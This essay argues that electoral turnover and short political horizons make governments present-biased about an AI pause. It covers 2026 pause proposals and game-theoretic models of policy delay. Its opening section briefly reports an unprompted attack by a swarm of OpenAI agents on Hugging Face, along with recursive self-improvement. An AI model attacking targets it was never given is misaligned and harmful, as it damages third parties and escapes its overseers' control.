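# Electoral turnover and short political horizons as a source of government myopia on AI risk

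## What an AI pause asks of an elected government

An AI pause is a government-imposed halt or slowdown in the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, which a small number of companies build. Supporters want to give researchers time to learn how to keep these systems under human control, and legislators time to decide what companies may do with them. Opponents argue that slower development would mean giving up growth, medical progress and national advantage.

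For an elected government, those losses and gains come at different times. Investors react to an announcement within days, but the benefits of a safer technology may take years to appear, and by then another party may hold office. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same mismatch in other fields, such as public debt and disaster prevention. Two ideas recur in this work. Turnover is the replacement of the incumbent (the party or leader in office) by a rival. The political horizon is how far ahead an incumbent expects to hold office and so to gain or lose from results.

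### Who would order a pause

In 2026 much of the pressure for government action came from inside the AI industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers had come to agree that progress might soon need slowing and that no single company could risk slowing down alone. In late July employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and later more than 1,300. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The request is modest, since the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge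 international coordination to pace automated research* points out. A government could grant all of it without slowing any company, and the larger sacrifice would come only when somebody used the tools.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, went further in September. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step needs government help because some coordination between companies is legally difficult. Amodei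 believes developers could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He thinks the same idea made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

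Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" but asked for legal speed limits. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these would let the government block models that independent testing finds unsafe, and might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A legally required wait is a slowdown that a government imposes, so it meets the definition of an AI pause even though Amodei does not call it one. Anthropic's decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks does not meet that definition because it was voluntary, and it required no sacrifice from any politician.

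The most direct proposal for a pause comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two men unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department is fully staffed and has written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Because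 the pause would begin early and last until the new department was ready, a government that passed such a law late in its term would be accountable for starting the pause but might leave a successor to end it.

Bodies other than Congress can also restrict AI. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the earlier restrictions. Those interventions concerned access to finished models, while an AI pause would extend to the development of new ones.

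### Why a data-centre moratorium is a separate measure

Sanders had already introduced another Senate bill in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed in June with a House version, which her office announced with nine cosponsors in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would forbid anyone to build or upgrade an AI data centre, including sites already under construction, until Congress passes laws on the federal review of AI products, on jobs and the sharing of wealth, and on electricity bills and the environment, and one of those laws expressly ends the moratorium. It would also ban the export of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. This is narrower than the "reasonable pause to the development of AI" that the sponsors describe in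 *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sanders's office, because the bill doesn't limit what companies train in the data centres they already run.

A moratorium of this kind would affect builders and their suppliers on the first day and AI models only later, as computing power ran short, though how much later is uncertain. Praveen Agrawal, who heads OakNorth's Indian operations, told NDTV (2026) that capacity already under construction should keep model upgrades on track through 2028. He was talking about data-centre curbs in general, but the Senate text would make builders stop work on those sites too, so the shortage would come sooner than he expects.

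### What a government gives up and what it buys

Investment losses appear first. After the Democrats won the November midterms, investors who expected closer scrutiny of data centres and slower AI development sold heavily, although no legislature had enacted anything. In a single day the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 4.4%, while Nvidia lost 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, according to NDTV. These falls reflect fears about data centres as well as a slowdown, so they are a poor estimate of what a pause would cost. They do suggest that an incumbent would face some of the losses before the policy took effect.

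A pause would also slow growth and science. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a slowdown could hold back new cures and abundant robotic labour. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would mean many more deaths. But those deaths also lie years ahead, and a government with a short horizon would overlook them as easily as it overlooks the benefits of safety. Short horizons therefore give extra weight only to the drawbacks of a pause that arrive early, such as falling share prices, cancelled projects and the appearance of losing ground to a rival.

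The rival in this case is China. President Trump, who has resisted sweeping federal oversight of AI, has said repeatedly that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei takes the worry about China seriously and wants any slowdown to come with restrictions on chip exports and protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. China has given little sign of welcoming the idea. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in the commentator Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

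How much a pause weakens a country's position depends on who else joins it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the objection about authoritarian states applies to a pause that America undertakes alone, and even then he thinks the American lead leaves room for it. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound all relevant parties. That is a fair demand, because a leader who rejects a pause for fear of China might change his mind after a successful negotiation, while one who would reject it under any treaty would not.

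A government that accepts these losses gets a lower probability of disaster in return. Amodei would use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), longer testing and more careful day-to-day operations. The benefit depends on developers using the time well, and thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build such systems safely at all. It also depends on when dangerous systems would otherwise appear, and forecasts of that date differ widely. The sooner they would appear, the more of the benefit comes during the term of the government that accepted the losses.

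Fist and Khan propose that the United States prepare now for a slowdown it may need later, through measures that do little harm if the risks prove overblown. Preparing is easier for an incumbent than pausing, though the payoff is just as distant.

### Discounting, present bias and time inconsistency

Economists use a discount factor, δ, to describe how much people value later results. It is the value of a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. With a monthly δ of 0.9, $100 next month is worth $90 today, and $100 in two months is worth $81.

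Suppose a man has to file a tax return. The paperwork is so tedious that he would pay $60 to escape it, and a refund of $100 arrives a month after he files. With δ = 0.9 per month, filing today is worth −60 + 90 = $30 to him, so he files. (A real person would hardly discount a single month so steeply; the figure keeps the sums easy.)

Now give him a present bias, written β, an extra reduction that applies to everything after the present. With β = 0.6, he multiplies every later result by 0.6 on top of the ordinary discount. Economists call this pattern quasi-hyperbolic discounting: a weight of 1 on the present and β × δᵏ on a result k periods away. The value of filing now depends on when he intends to do it:

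- Filing today is worth −60 + 0.6 × 90 = −$6.
- Filing next month, as he sees it today, is worth 0.6 × (−54 + 81) = $16.20, because the paperwork and the refund now both lie in the future and β shrinks them equally.

He therefore puts the paperwork off and sincerely means to do it next month. When next month comes, filing right away is again worth −$6, so he puts it off again. Economists call this time inconsistency, because his preference changes when the month arrives even though he has learned nothing new.

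Write c for the immediate cost and b for the benefit one period later. The man would rather never file than file today, yet wants to file next month, whenever

βδb < c < δb.

In the example, the three numbers are 54, 60 and 90. Delaying can also look better outside this range. With a refund of $120, filing today is worth $4.80, which is better than never filing, but filing next month looks better at $25.92. The same comparison can recur every month, so a person can keep putting off a task that is worth doing now.

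His neighbour has no present bias (β = 1) but discounts the future far more heavily (δ = 0.5). For her, filing today is worth −60 + 50 = −$10, filing next month is worth −30 + 25 = −$5, and filing in two months is worth −$2.50. The loss shrinks the further off the filing is but never becomes a gain, so she never plans to file. She is myopic, in that she gives too little weight to later results, but she is consistent, because she makes no plan that she later abandons.

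### A government that never wants the policy, and one that always wants it next term

For an AI pause, c is the investment and position against rivals that a country gives up early, b is the later reduction in risk, and a period may be a whole term of office. A government like the neighbour is merely myopic. It opposes a pause this term and doesn't want one next term either. A government like the man with the tax return thinks a pause is sound policy and supports starting one after the next election, but when that time comes, it decides the timing is wrong.

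A myopic government and a time-inconsistent one look alike in any single year, because neither pauses AI development. A bill that set a pause for a later date would show which kind a government is. The myopic government would vote it down, while the time-inconsistent government would pass it and then move to postpone the pause as the date approached. A law that is hard to repeal could hold a time-inconsistent government to its plan, but a myopic government has no plan to pause and would never pass such a law.

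Some governments that refuse a pause have neither fault. A government may give the future heavy weight and still conclude that the risks are small, or that a rival would overtake it during the pause. It then believes that the cost c exceeds the discounted benefit δb even with a high δ, and its refusal is a judgement about AI that may be right or wrong. A critic who calls such a government myopic has to show that it would accept the same pause at the same cost if the benefits arrived sooner.

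The man who puts off his tax return until next month will still be the one who files it, but an incumbent who leaves a pause to the next term may be leaving it to an opponent. Does the chance of losing office, or the wish to keep it, merely make a government myopic about an AI pause, or does it make the government repeatedly want a pause, but always in the next term?

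## Why expecting to lose office can make a government present-biased

A party that expects to spend some of its future in opposition can be present-biased even if none of its members is. It only has to care less about how the country fares while it is out of office. Economists have derived this from consistent discounting and the odds of winning elections. Whether the party becomes present-biased or just myopic depends on what it expects after a defeat.

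### A puzzle about government debt

The argument grew out of a question about why countries repay foreign lenders. In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that a country with access to good enough investments would at some point gain by defaulting and saving the money it owed. Lenders who foresaw this would never lend, but countries do get loans. In his 2003 MIT doctoral thesis, *Essays in macroeconomics and political economy*, Manuel Amador answered that a country whose parties alternate in power cannot keep up the saving. An incumbent with a low chance of staying in office is unwilling to save, and it knows that whoever governs next will be just as impatient. The country therefore repays its debts because it will soon want to borrow again.

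Amador (2004), in *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, added that these politicians face the same problem as a consumer who discounts hyperbolically, meaning that he discounts a delay from today to tomorrow more heavily than an equal delay in the distant future. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simplified version of that pattern. Aguiar and Amador (2011), in *Growth in the Shadow of Expropriation*, built the idea into a model of economic growth. Furusawa and Lai (2013), in *A Theory of Government Procrastination*, applied it to a single policy with an upfront cost and lasting benefits, which roughly describes an AI pause.

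### How the odds of losing office become a present bias

A simple model has two parties, and each period is one term of office. The parties and the citizens share a discount factor, δ. A party counts public benefits and costs at full value, 1, when it governs and at α, the out-of-office weight, when it is in opposition, where α lies between 0 and 1. The probability that today's incumbent will be in office k terms from now is p(k).

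From where the incumbent stands, a result k terms away may arrive in either of two situations. With probability p(k) the party will be governing and will count the result in full. With probability 1 − p(k) it will be in opposition and will count only the fraction α. Averaging the two and applying the ordinary discount gives the party's weight on that term:

δᵏ × [p(k) + (1 − p(k))α].

The present term has a weight of 1, because the incumbent is certainly in office now.

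Suppose that holding office gives no advantage at the next election, so that the party wins with the same probability p whether or not it is governing at the time. Then p(k) equals p for every future term, and the bracket is the same number each time:

β = α + (1 − α)p.

The weights are therefore 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Uncertainty about office shrinks every future term by the same proportion and leaves the present term unchanged. Aguiar and Amador reach this result using a different scale. They set the weight at 1 in opposition and above 1 in office, so α is 1 divided by their in-office weight.

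Suppose δ is 0.8 per four-year term, a discount rate of a little under 6% a year. Suppose also that the two parties are equally strong, so p = 0.5, and that a party in opposition cares nothing for public results, so α = 0. Then β is 0.5, and the incumbent's weights on this term and the next three are 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, while the citizens' are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. The incumbent's weight falls by 60% between this term and the next, and the citizens' by 20%. After that, both fall by 20% a term.

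Suppose a policy costs 60 at once and brings a benefit of 100 one term later. Citizens value it at −60 + 80 = 20 and want it today, but the incumbent values it at −60 + 40 = −20 and refuses. The incumbent would still like the country to adopt the policy next term, because it weights next term's cost by 0.4 and the following term's benefit by 0.32, which gives −24 + 32 = 8. But when next term begins, whichever party is in power values immediate adoption at −20 and also refuses.

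Election odds cancel out when an incumbent compares two future dates. It has an even chance of governing next term, when the cost of acting later would arrive, and the same chance the term after, when the benefit would follow. If it acts today, it bears the cost while it is certainly in office, but the benefit comes when it may not be. Furusawa and Lai describe a ruling party in this position as wishing that a future government would act, whether that government is its own or its rival's. How long the country then waits depends on what each party expects of the other.

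More parties make the bias stronger. Aguiar and Amador's model allows any number of parties, and with five equally strong ones and α = 0, β drops to 0.2. Parties of unequal strength differ in their bias. If one of two parties wins 70% of elections regardless of who governs, its β is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.3, although both are equally patient. The model gives one party sole control at a time, so it fits countries with coalition governments less well.

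### Incumbents with an advantage, and incumbents who never return

In practice, holding office often helps a party win the next election. Suppose the governing party has a 70% chance of winning each election. Today's incumbent then has a 70% chance of governing next term and a 58% chance the term after, because it can win twice (49%) or lose and then return to office (9%). Its chance falls towards 50% in later terms.

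With δ = 0.8 and α = 0 as before, it gives next term 0.56 of the weight it gives this one. The term after that gets 0.66 of next term's weight, the one after that gets 0.73 of its predecessor's, and the ratio keeps rising towards the citizens' 0.8. Furusawa and Lai prove that the ratio always rises like this when incumbents have an advantage and α is below 1. The bias therefore fades gradually, whereas in the even-odds case it applied only between this term and the next.

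The opposite extreme is a party that never returns to office after a defeat. If it has a 50% chance of surviving each election and α is 0, its chance of governing is 0.5 next term, 0.25 the term after and 0.125 the term after that. Each term's weight is 0.4 times the previous term's, however far ahead the party looks. The table applies all these weights to the same policy, which has a cost of 60 and a benefit of 100 one term later.

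| | Citizens | Party with even odds at every election | Party that wins 70% of elections it fights from office | Party that never returns after a defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on next term | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| Weight two terms ahead | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.371 | 0.16 |
| Weight three terms ahead | 0.512 | 0.256 | 0.272 | 0.064 |
| Value of acting now | 20 | −20 | −4 | −20 |
| Value of acting next term | 16 | 8 | 3.5 | −8 |
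| Value of acting in two terms | 12.8 | 6.4 | 5 | −3.2 |

The party that never returns is like the neighbour who discounted heavily but had no present bias. It is myopic but consistent, because it never plans to adopt the policy. The same is true of Aguiar and Amador's limiting case of a "dictator for life", who cares nothing for the country once he has lost power. A chance of losing office therefore produces present bias only if the party also expects that it may return, or still gives some weight to public results while in opposition. Established parties usually expect to return, but many individual leaders do not. A leader who thinks only of his own time in office may therefore be myopic without being present-biased, even when his party is present-biased.

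An incumbency advantage also makes the preferred delay longer in this example. The party with even odds would most like the country to act next term, while the party with the advantage would rather wait two terms. That party is less averse to acting now, though, because it has a 70% rather than a 50% chance of being in office to enjoy the benefit. But Aguiar and Amador warn against assuming that a high chance of re-election makes an incumbent patient. They compare a party's chance of governing next term with its chance in the long run, because a party that is safe for now but unlikely to return has good reason to take advantage of its current time in office. They point out that governments in Asia and Latin America change about equally often, but that the changes in Latin America are far more likely to be major ones, such as military coups. On their account, this makes holding office now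 matter more in Latin America.

Present bias and myopia also have different long-run effects. In Aguiar and Amador's model, political competition slows growth, but the economy eventually reaches the best level of investment if citizens discount at the world interest rate. Every incumbent discounts the distant future just as citizens do and is willing to support a path to that level. In related models where governments are impatient at every date, investment stays too low permanently.

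### Why a party would care less in opposition

The result depends on α being below 1. If α were 1, β would also be 1, and a party would weigh the future as citizens do, however often office changed hands. β also approaches 1 as p does, because a party that is sure of governing has no rival to leave anything to. In the worked case, an incumbent with even odds would rather act now than never if α were above 0.5, because β would then exceed 0.75 and the benefit would outweigh the cost. It would still prefer to wait a term unless α were above 0.875.

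Furusawa and Lai justify a low α by arguing that good results help the party in power. Sound infrastructure and welfare provision help a government carry out its preferred policies more efficiently. Contented citizens also give it political capital, some of which is used up by the early burdens of a policy. Aguiar and Amador add that parties may disagree about what the government should spend money on, so a given sum is worth more to the party that chooses how to spend it. Corrupt incumbents may also take a disproportionate share for themselves or their supporters. Another possible explanation is that the responsibilities or temptations of power change how politicians weigh the present against the future while they are in office.

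Harstad and Kessler (2024) study environmental policy in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* and find the same formula for β. They assume each dollar left in the budget has extra value for the party in power, because the parties' priorities differ or the incumbent is corrupt. The larger that extra value, the lower α becomes.

These reasons do not apply equally to every policy. Disagreement over spending matters when a future government can direct the proceeds, and corruption matters when there is money to take. The argument from political capital applies more broadly, but it may also imply a negative α. If good results help whichever party is governing, an opposition party could prefer that its rival fail. Furusawa and Lai rule out a negative α by assumption. A disaster that would harm politicians whether or not they held office would instead move α towards 1.

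### Patient voters and fixed odds

Everyone in these models discounts the future at a constant rate. Furusawa and Lai deliberately give parties and citizens the same discount factor, to rule out delay caused by politicians being less patient than the people they govern. Real voters may not discount this way. *Government policy with time inconsistent voters*, by Bisin and colleagues, considers a decisive voter who is present-biased and finds that government debt can then become high.

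Harstad and Kessler list several other possible causes of present bias. Politicians may be present-biased because people generally are. A well-meaning government may become time-inconsistent when it serves citizens who discount at different rates, or when it is unsure what the right rate is. Parents who care about both their children and their grandchildren may also become time-inconsistent. A government could therefore be present-biased even with α = 1 or certain re-election, so evidence that it kept wanting to act later would not show that elections were the cause.

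The basic model also assumes that a party's odds of winning don't depend on what the government does about the policy. This is doubtful for a decision as prominent as an AI pause, which voters might well reward or punish, though it is reasonable for a minor project. When Furusawa and Lai let voters reward the party that acts, the policy generally becomes easier to adopt.

A present bias in each incumbent does not guarantee a bad result for the country either. In the second chapter of his thesis, Amador considers a repeated game between two parties that take turns in power. The party in office can spend all the government's income on itself and save nothing. If both parties always do this, they get the worst outcome the game can sustain. But he argues that long-lived parties, which face each other term after term, might be expected to coordinate on something better.

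### Short tenure and government debt in three countries

Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2017), in *Endogenous Political Turnover and Fluctuations in Sovereign Default Risk*, used turnover to explain why economists have had to assume implausibly impatient governments in their models of government debt. These models usually treat the government as a benevolent dictator who wants what citizens want. Chatterjee and Eyigungor report that, to reproduce how much emerging economies borrow and how much extra interest lenders demand for the risk of default, this dictator needs a discount rate of 17.4% a year for Mexico, 11.5% for Peru and 20.2% for Turkey.

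The next model replaces the dictator with two politicians who contest elections. Whoever is in power diverts a little public money to private use, which can still be worth a great deal to one person. An election comes every four years on average, and in the simplest version the incumbent wins half the time. This model matches the same average debts and interest rates with a discount rate of only 5.1% a year in all three countries. The expectation of a short tenure accounts for the rest of the impatience.

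That shows turnover can explain low discount factors, but not that it does. Chatterjee and Eyigungor chose the out-of-office weight to make the model fit. In their fullest version it was 0.16 for Mexico, 0.66 for Peru and 0.23 for Turkey, so an opposition politician in Peru would care roughly four times as much about public spending as one in Mexico. They inferred that difference from the interest lenders charged, without observing politicians' behavior in either country. They also report that the simple turnover model is "indistinguishable" from the benevolent dictator model once both are fitted to the same facts. For Mexico, both models give the extra interest a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, while the actual figure is 2.50.

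The fullest version of the model supports the idea better. Voters are more likely to remove a leader when growth is weak, so his patience depends on his chances of staying in office. If he is almost certain to win, he discounts the future as citizens do. If his chances worsen, he borrows more and tolerates a greater risk of default. Linking elections to growth raised the standard deviation for Mexico from 0.66 to 1.70, a figure that Chatterjee and Eyigungor had not fitted the model to match. It also brought the result for Turkey closer to the actual figure, but for Peru it gave 3.20, compared with an actual 1.96. They attribute Peru's mismatch to missing interest-rate data for the turbulent 1980s.

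One of Chatterjee and Eyigungor's results resembles the postponement of a costly policy. A leader who expects to lose office has less reason to default on debt than one who expects to stay, because default hurts immediately while the relief from debt payments comes later. They suggest that this could explain why unpopular governments often put off a default and why a change of leadership often brings one on.

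### Why behaviour alone may not reveal β

The dictator in the standard debt models discounts the future heavily but at a constant rate, so he is myopic but consistent over time. Politicians who take turns in power are present-biased, by Furusawa and Lai's reasoning. Models of both fit the same average debts and interest rates, which suggests that we may learn little from a government's borrowing about whether it is consistently myopic or present-biased.

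Tsukahara (2019), in *Present bias and endogenous fiscal deficits*, proves a version of this. He starts from a model by Jaejoon Woo in which two ministers share a budget and each spends on the public good he prefers. Woo's ministers discount the future at a constant rate, and the risk of losing office only raises that rate. Tsukahara gives the ministers a present bias instead. He finds that they spend and borrow as much as Woo's do, provided that both kinds of minister put the same total value on a constant stream of future benefits.

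Suppose the interest rate is 5%. Time-consistent ministers who face a 5% risk of removal each period discount at 10%, so they value an endless benefit of 1 per period, starting next period, at 1/0.10 = 10. Present-biased ministers who have a long-run discount rate of 5% and also halve the value of all future benefits (β = 0.5) value it at 0.5/0.05, which is also 10. An observer who saw only their budgets couldn't tell which ministers were present-biased. In general, the risk of removal that has the same effect as a given β is (1/β − 1) times the interest rate, so a greater risk of losing office corresponds to a stronger present bias.

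The proof requires benefits to follow a logarithmic formula, under which each further dollar adds less than the last, and each minister to spend a fixed share of the government's net wealth. The present-biased ministers must also foresee that they will be tempted again. Tsukahara says that the result may not hold under other assumptions.

He also assumes that nobody can make a binding commitment, which leaves out a case where the two kinds of government would behave differently. Harstad and Kessler argue that a present-biased government has a reason to sign international treaties that a consistent one lacks, since a treaty can force its successors to do what it keeps postponing.

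Tsukahara's result also concerns spending that ministers adjust every period, rather than a single indivisible policy that a government either adopts in a given term or does not. For that kind of policy, Furusawa and Lai expect that a government that is only myopic will act at once or never, but that a country with present-biased parties may act after a delay.

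## When such a government leaves a costly policy to its successor

How long such a delay lasts depends on the cost of the policy and on what each party expects its rival to do. Furusawa and Lai analyse both factors in a game between two parties. The parties are present-biased in every case, but the outcomes range from no delay to permanent inaction.

### The rules of the game

In each term, one party governs and decides whether to enact a policy. Enacting it costs the country c once and brings a benefit of 1 in that term and every later term. If the incumbent doesn't enact it, the next government faces the same choice. The game ends when a government enacts the policy, because no later government can repeal it. An AI pause is different in this respect, since a successor could lift it.

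Citizens value the benefits at 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.8 per term, the total is 5, so whenever c is below 5, citizens gain from the policy and want it at once.

Suppose again that the parties have even odds at every election and care nothing for public results while in opposition. The incumbent's weights on later terms, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, then add up to 2. It can compare three possibilities:

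- If it acts now, it gets 1 + 2 − c, or 3 − c.
- If whoever governs next term acts, it gets 2 − 0.4c. It forgoes this term's benefit, but the cost counts for only 0.4c, because it comes a term later and the party may by then be in opposition.
- If nobody ever acts, it gets nothing.

Acting now is better than acting next term when c is below 1.67, and better than never acting when c is below 3. More generally, if a party wins each election with probability p, whether or not it is governing at the time, these thresholds become 1/(1 − δp) and [1 − δ(1 − p)]/(1 − δ). This still assumes that the party does not care about public results while in opposition.

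### What two equally strong parties do

Furusawa and Lai look for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither party could gain by changing only its own strategy. They start with strategies in which a party makes the same choice, or acts with the same probability, every time it is in office and the policy is still undone.

When the policy costs less than 1.67, both parties act as soon as they take office. At c = 1.5, for example, the incumbent gets 1.5 from acting now and would get only 1.4 if action next term were certain. Present bias doesn't change the outcome here, because the policy's cost is low enough to make it worthwhile even to a party that expects to miss half of the later benefits.

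When the cost c is above 3, neither party ever acts. At c = 4, the incumbent values action now at −1 and action next term at 2 − 1.6 = +0.4, and so does every successor. Each government would therefore like the next one to adopt the policy but won't adopt it itself, even though citizens would gain 1 from it.

Between the two thresholds, each party's best choice depends on what its rival does. A party does better to enact the policy itself if its rival never will, but it prefers to wait if the rival always acts when in office, because the rival may soon bear the cost and the party would still receive later benefits worth 2. There are therefore three possible equilibria: party A always acts and party B never does, B always acts and A never does, or each acts with some probability.

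That probability has to make the other party indifferent between acting and waiting. With the numbers used here it comes to

(3 − c) / 2(c − 1).

At c = 2 each government acts with probability 0.5. An incumbent that acts gets 3 − 2 = 1. If it waits, it has a one-in-two chance of governing next term, when its prospects will again be worth 1. There is a one-in-four chance that its rival governs and acts, which gives the incumbent 2, and a one-in-four chance that the rival governs and waits, which leaves the incumbent with prospects worth 1. The average is 1.25, which discounting by 0.8 reduces to 1, so the incumbent does equally well by acting or waiting.

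The probability makes more sense as one party's uncertainty about what the other will do, because no cabinet decides a policy like this at random. The table gives the results for four costs, using the equilibrium in which both parties behave alike.

| Cost, c | Citizens' gain from acting now | Incumbent's value of acting now | Incumbent's value of action next term | Chance that a government acts | Expected wait | Citizens' loss from the delay |
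|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 1/2 | 1 term | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 | 5 terms | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0 | For ever | 1 |

With four-year terms, a modest increase in the cost c, from 2 to 2.5, lengthens the wait from four years to twenty. Citizens lose most when governments neglect a policy whose cost is just above the upper threshold, because they forgo a gain of almost 2. Governments also neglect more expensive policies, but those would have benefited citizens less.

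The equilibrium in which only one party acts can be much quicker. At c = 2.5, the country waits only until that party next governs, which takes one term on average with even odds, counting from before an election. Furusawa and Lai's theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a country will end up in, so for mid-range costs it predicts that some delay is likely but gives no single figure for its length.

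The game's prediction for an AI pause depends on c, which nobody can estimate with confidence while estimates of the danger differ so widely. A government that thought the danger very large would see the costs of a pause as small relative to its benefits. If some of those benefits came early, it would act at once despite its present bias. The game therefore does not explain well why a government that shares the fears of the strongest supporters of a pause would fail to act. It better fits a government that thinks the benefits of a pause only moderately exceed its costs.

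### When one party is stronger

If the parties have unequal chances of winning, their thresholds differ, which gives five ranges of cost instead of three. Suppose party A wins 60% of elections and party B 40%, regardless of which party is in office, and δ is still 0.8.

| Cost, c | Party A (wins 60%) | Party B (wins 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.47 | Acts | Acts |
| 1.47 to 1.92 | Acts, whatever B would do | Waits for A |
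| 1.92 to 2.6 | Acts, waits or acts at random, depending on B | Acts, waits or acts at random, depending on A |
| 2.6 to 3.4 | Acts, because B never will | Never acts |
| 3.4 to 5 | Never acts | Never acts |

Party A has the weaker present bias, so it is more willing to act than it would be if both parties were equally likely to win, and party B is less willing. If A wins more than about 69% of elections, the middle range disappears, and A alone acts on every policy whose cost is neither very low nor very high.

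A dominant party can therefore delay low-cost policies and speed up high-cost ones. At c = 1.5, two equally strong parties would both act immediately, but with a 60–40 split in A's favor, B stops acting and the chance of action in a given term falls from 100% to 60%. At c = 3.2, equally strong parties would never act, but with the same split A does, so the chance rises from 0% to 60%. At c = 4, equally strong parties would also never act, and A enacts the policy only if it wins at least 75% of elections.

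In the middle range, the party that wins fewer elections can be responsible for most of the action. At c = 2.2, in the equilibrium where both parties act at random, A acts only 14% of the time when it governs, while B, the weaker party, acts 62.5% of the time. A has more to gain from the policy, so B must be more likely to act for A to find waiting as attractive as acting. The overall chance of action is still one in three per term, as it would be with equal parties.

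Furusawa and Lai suggest that China may illustrate how dominance helps with expensive policies. Its high-speed railway grew from 649 km in 2008 to nearly 8,400 km a few years later. But they call such evidence anecdotal, and it is weak support for a theory about elections. A government without electoral rivals differs from a democratic one in many ways besides its time horizon, such as how easily it can override objections to a railway.

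An incumbency advantage has a simpler effect than the dominance of one party. Suppose the parties are evenly matched, but whichever governs has a 70% chance of winning the next election. Both thresholds then rise, from 1.67 to 2.27 and from 3 to 3.24, so governments act at once on more policies and give up on fewer. *Endogenous Present-Bias and Policy Implementation* (Furusawa and Lai, 2008), an early version of the theory, also allows for incumbents to be at a disadvantage. If incumbents win only 40% of the time, the thresholds fall to 1.47 and 2.93. Where voters tire quickly of whoever is in power, the parties would therefore be more willing to leave policies to each other.

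### Enacting a policy a little at a time

The policies discussed so far are all-or-nothing, like building a bridge. Governments can carry out other policies in parts. For example, a country can cut some of its tariffs and keep the rest, and each cut brings some of the benefit.

Furusawa and Lai show that, for costs in the middle range, the parties can enact the policy gradually instead of randomizing over whether to enact it all at once. Each government enacts a fixed share of whatever remains, equal to the probability with which it would have enacted the whole. At c = 2, the first government enacts half of the policy, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. At c = 2.5, each government enacts a sixth of the remainder, so more than half is in place only after four terms.

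Governments can also enact in instalments some policies above the upper threshold, which neither party would ever enact whole. Suppose again that c = 4, and that each government enacts a tenth of what remains. The first government loses 0.1 on its own tenth, because enacting the whole policy now is worth −1 to it. But it values the later instalments at about 0.129 in total, since their costs fall in terms that it discounts more heavily. Its net gain is about 0.029, provided that its successors continue.

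Under a trigger strategy, both parties stop enacting the policy if any government departs from the agreed share. A government that skips its turn avoids a loss of 0.1 but forfeits later instalments worth more than that, so it keeps to the plan. At c = 4, this works for any share below a sixth. Once c reaches 4.33, it fails for every fixed share, even though citizens would still benefit from the policy.

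The process can never finish, because a party asked to complete the policy would lose on the last piece and, with no further instalments to look forward to, would refuse. The government before it would foresee this and refuse as well, and so on back to the start. Progress is also slow: if each government enacts a tenth of what remains, the parties need seven terms, or 28 years, to enact half of the policy.

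A merely myopic government that placed a negative value on acting now would not take part in such a scheme, because the promise of later instalments would not induce it to act. Furusawa and Lai therefore attribute this kind of gradual progress to present bias alone, whereas the instalments in the middle range also reflect each party's hope that the other will act instead.

A weakness of the trigger strategy is that, after a lapse, both parties would do better to start again than to punish each other forever. If each expects the other to forgive, the threat no longer deters an incumbent from skipping its turn. The arrangement is more believable between parties that have another reason to keep their word.

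Furusawa and Lai suggest that gradual enactment may explain why the United States, Japan and European countries opened their markets slowly. These countries had large industries to protect from imports, including farming, so liberalisation was costly. Singapore and Hong Kong had small industries of this kind and opened up much further. But Singapore's openness might be due to the low cost of free trade or to its government's security in office, since Furusawa and Lai also name its People's Action Party as a case of long dominance.

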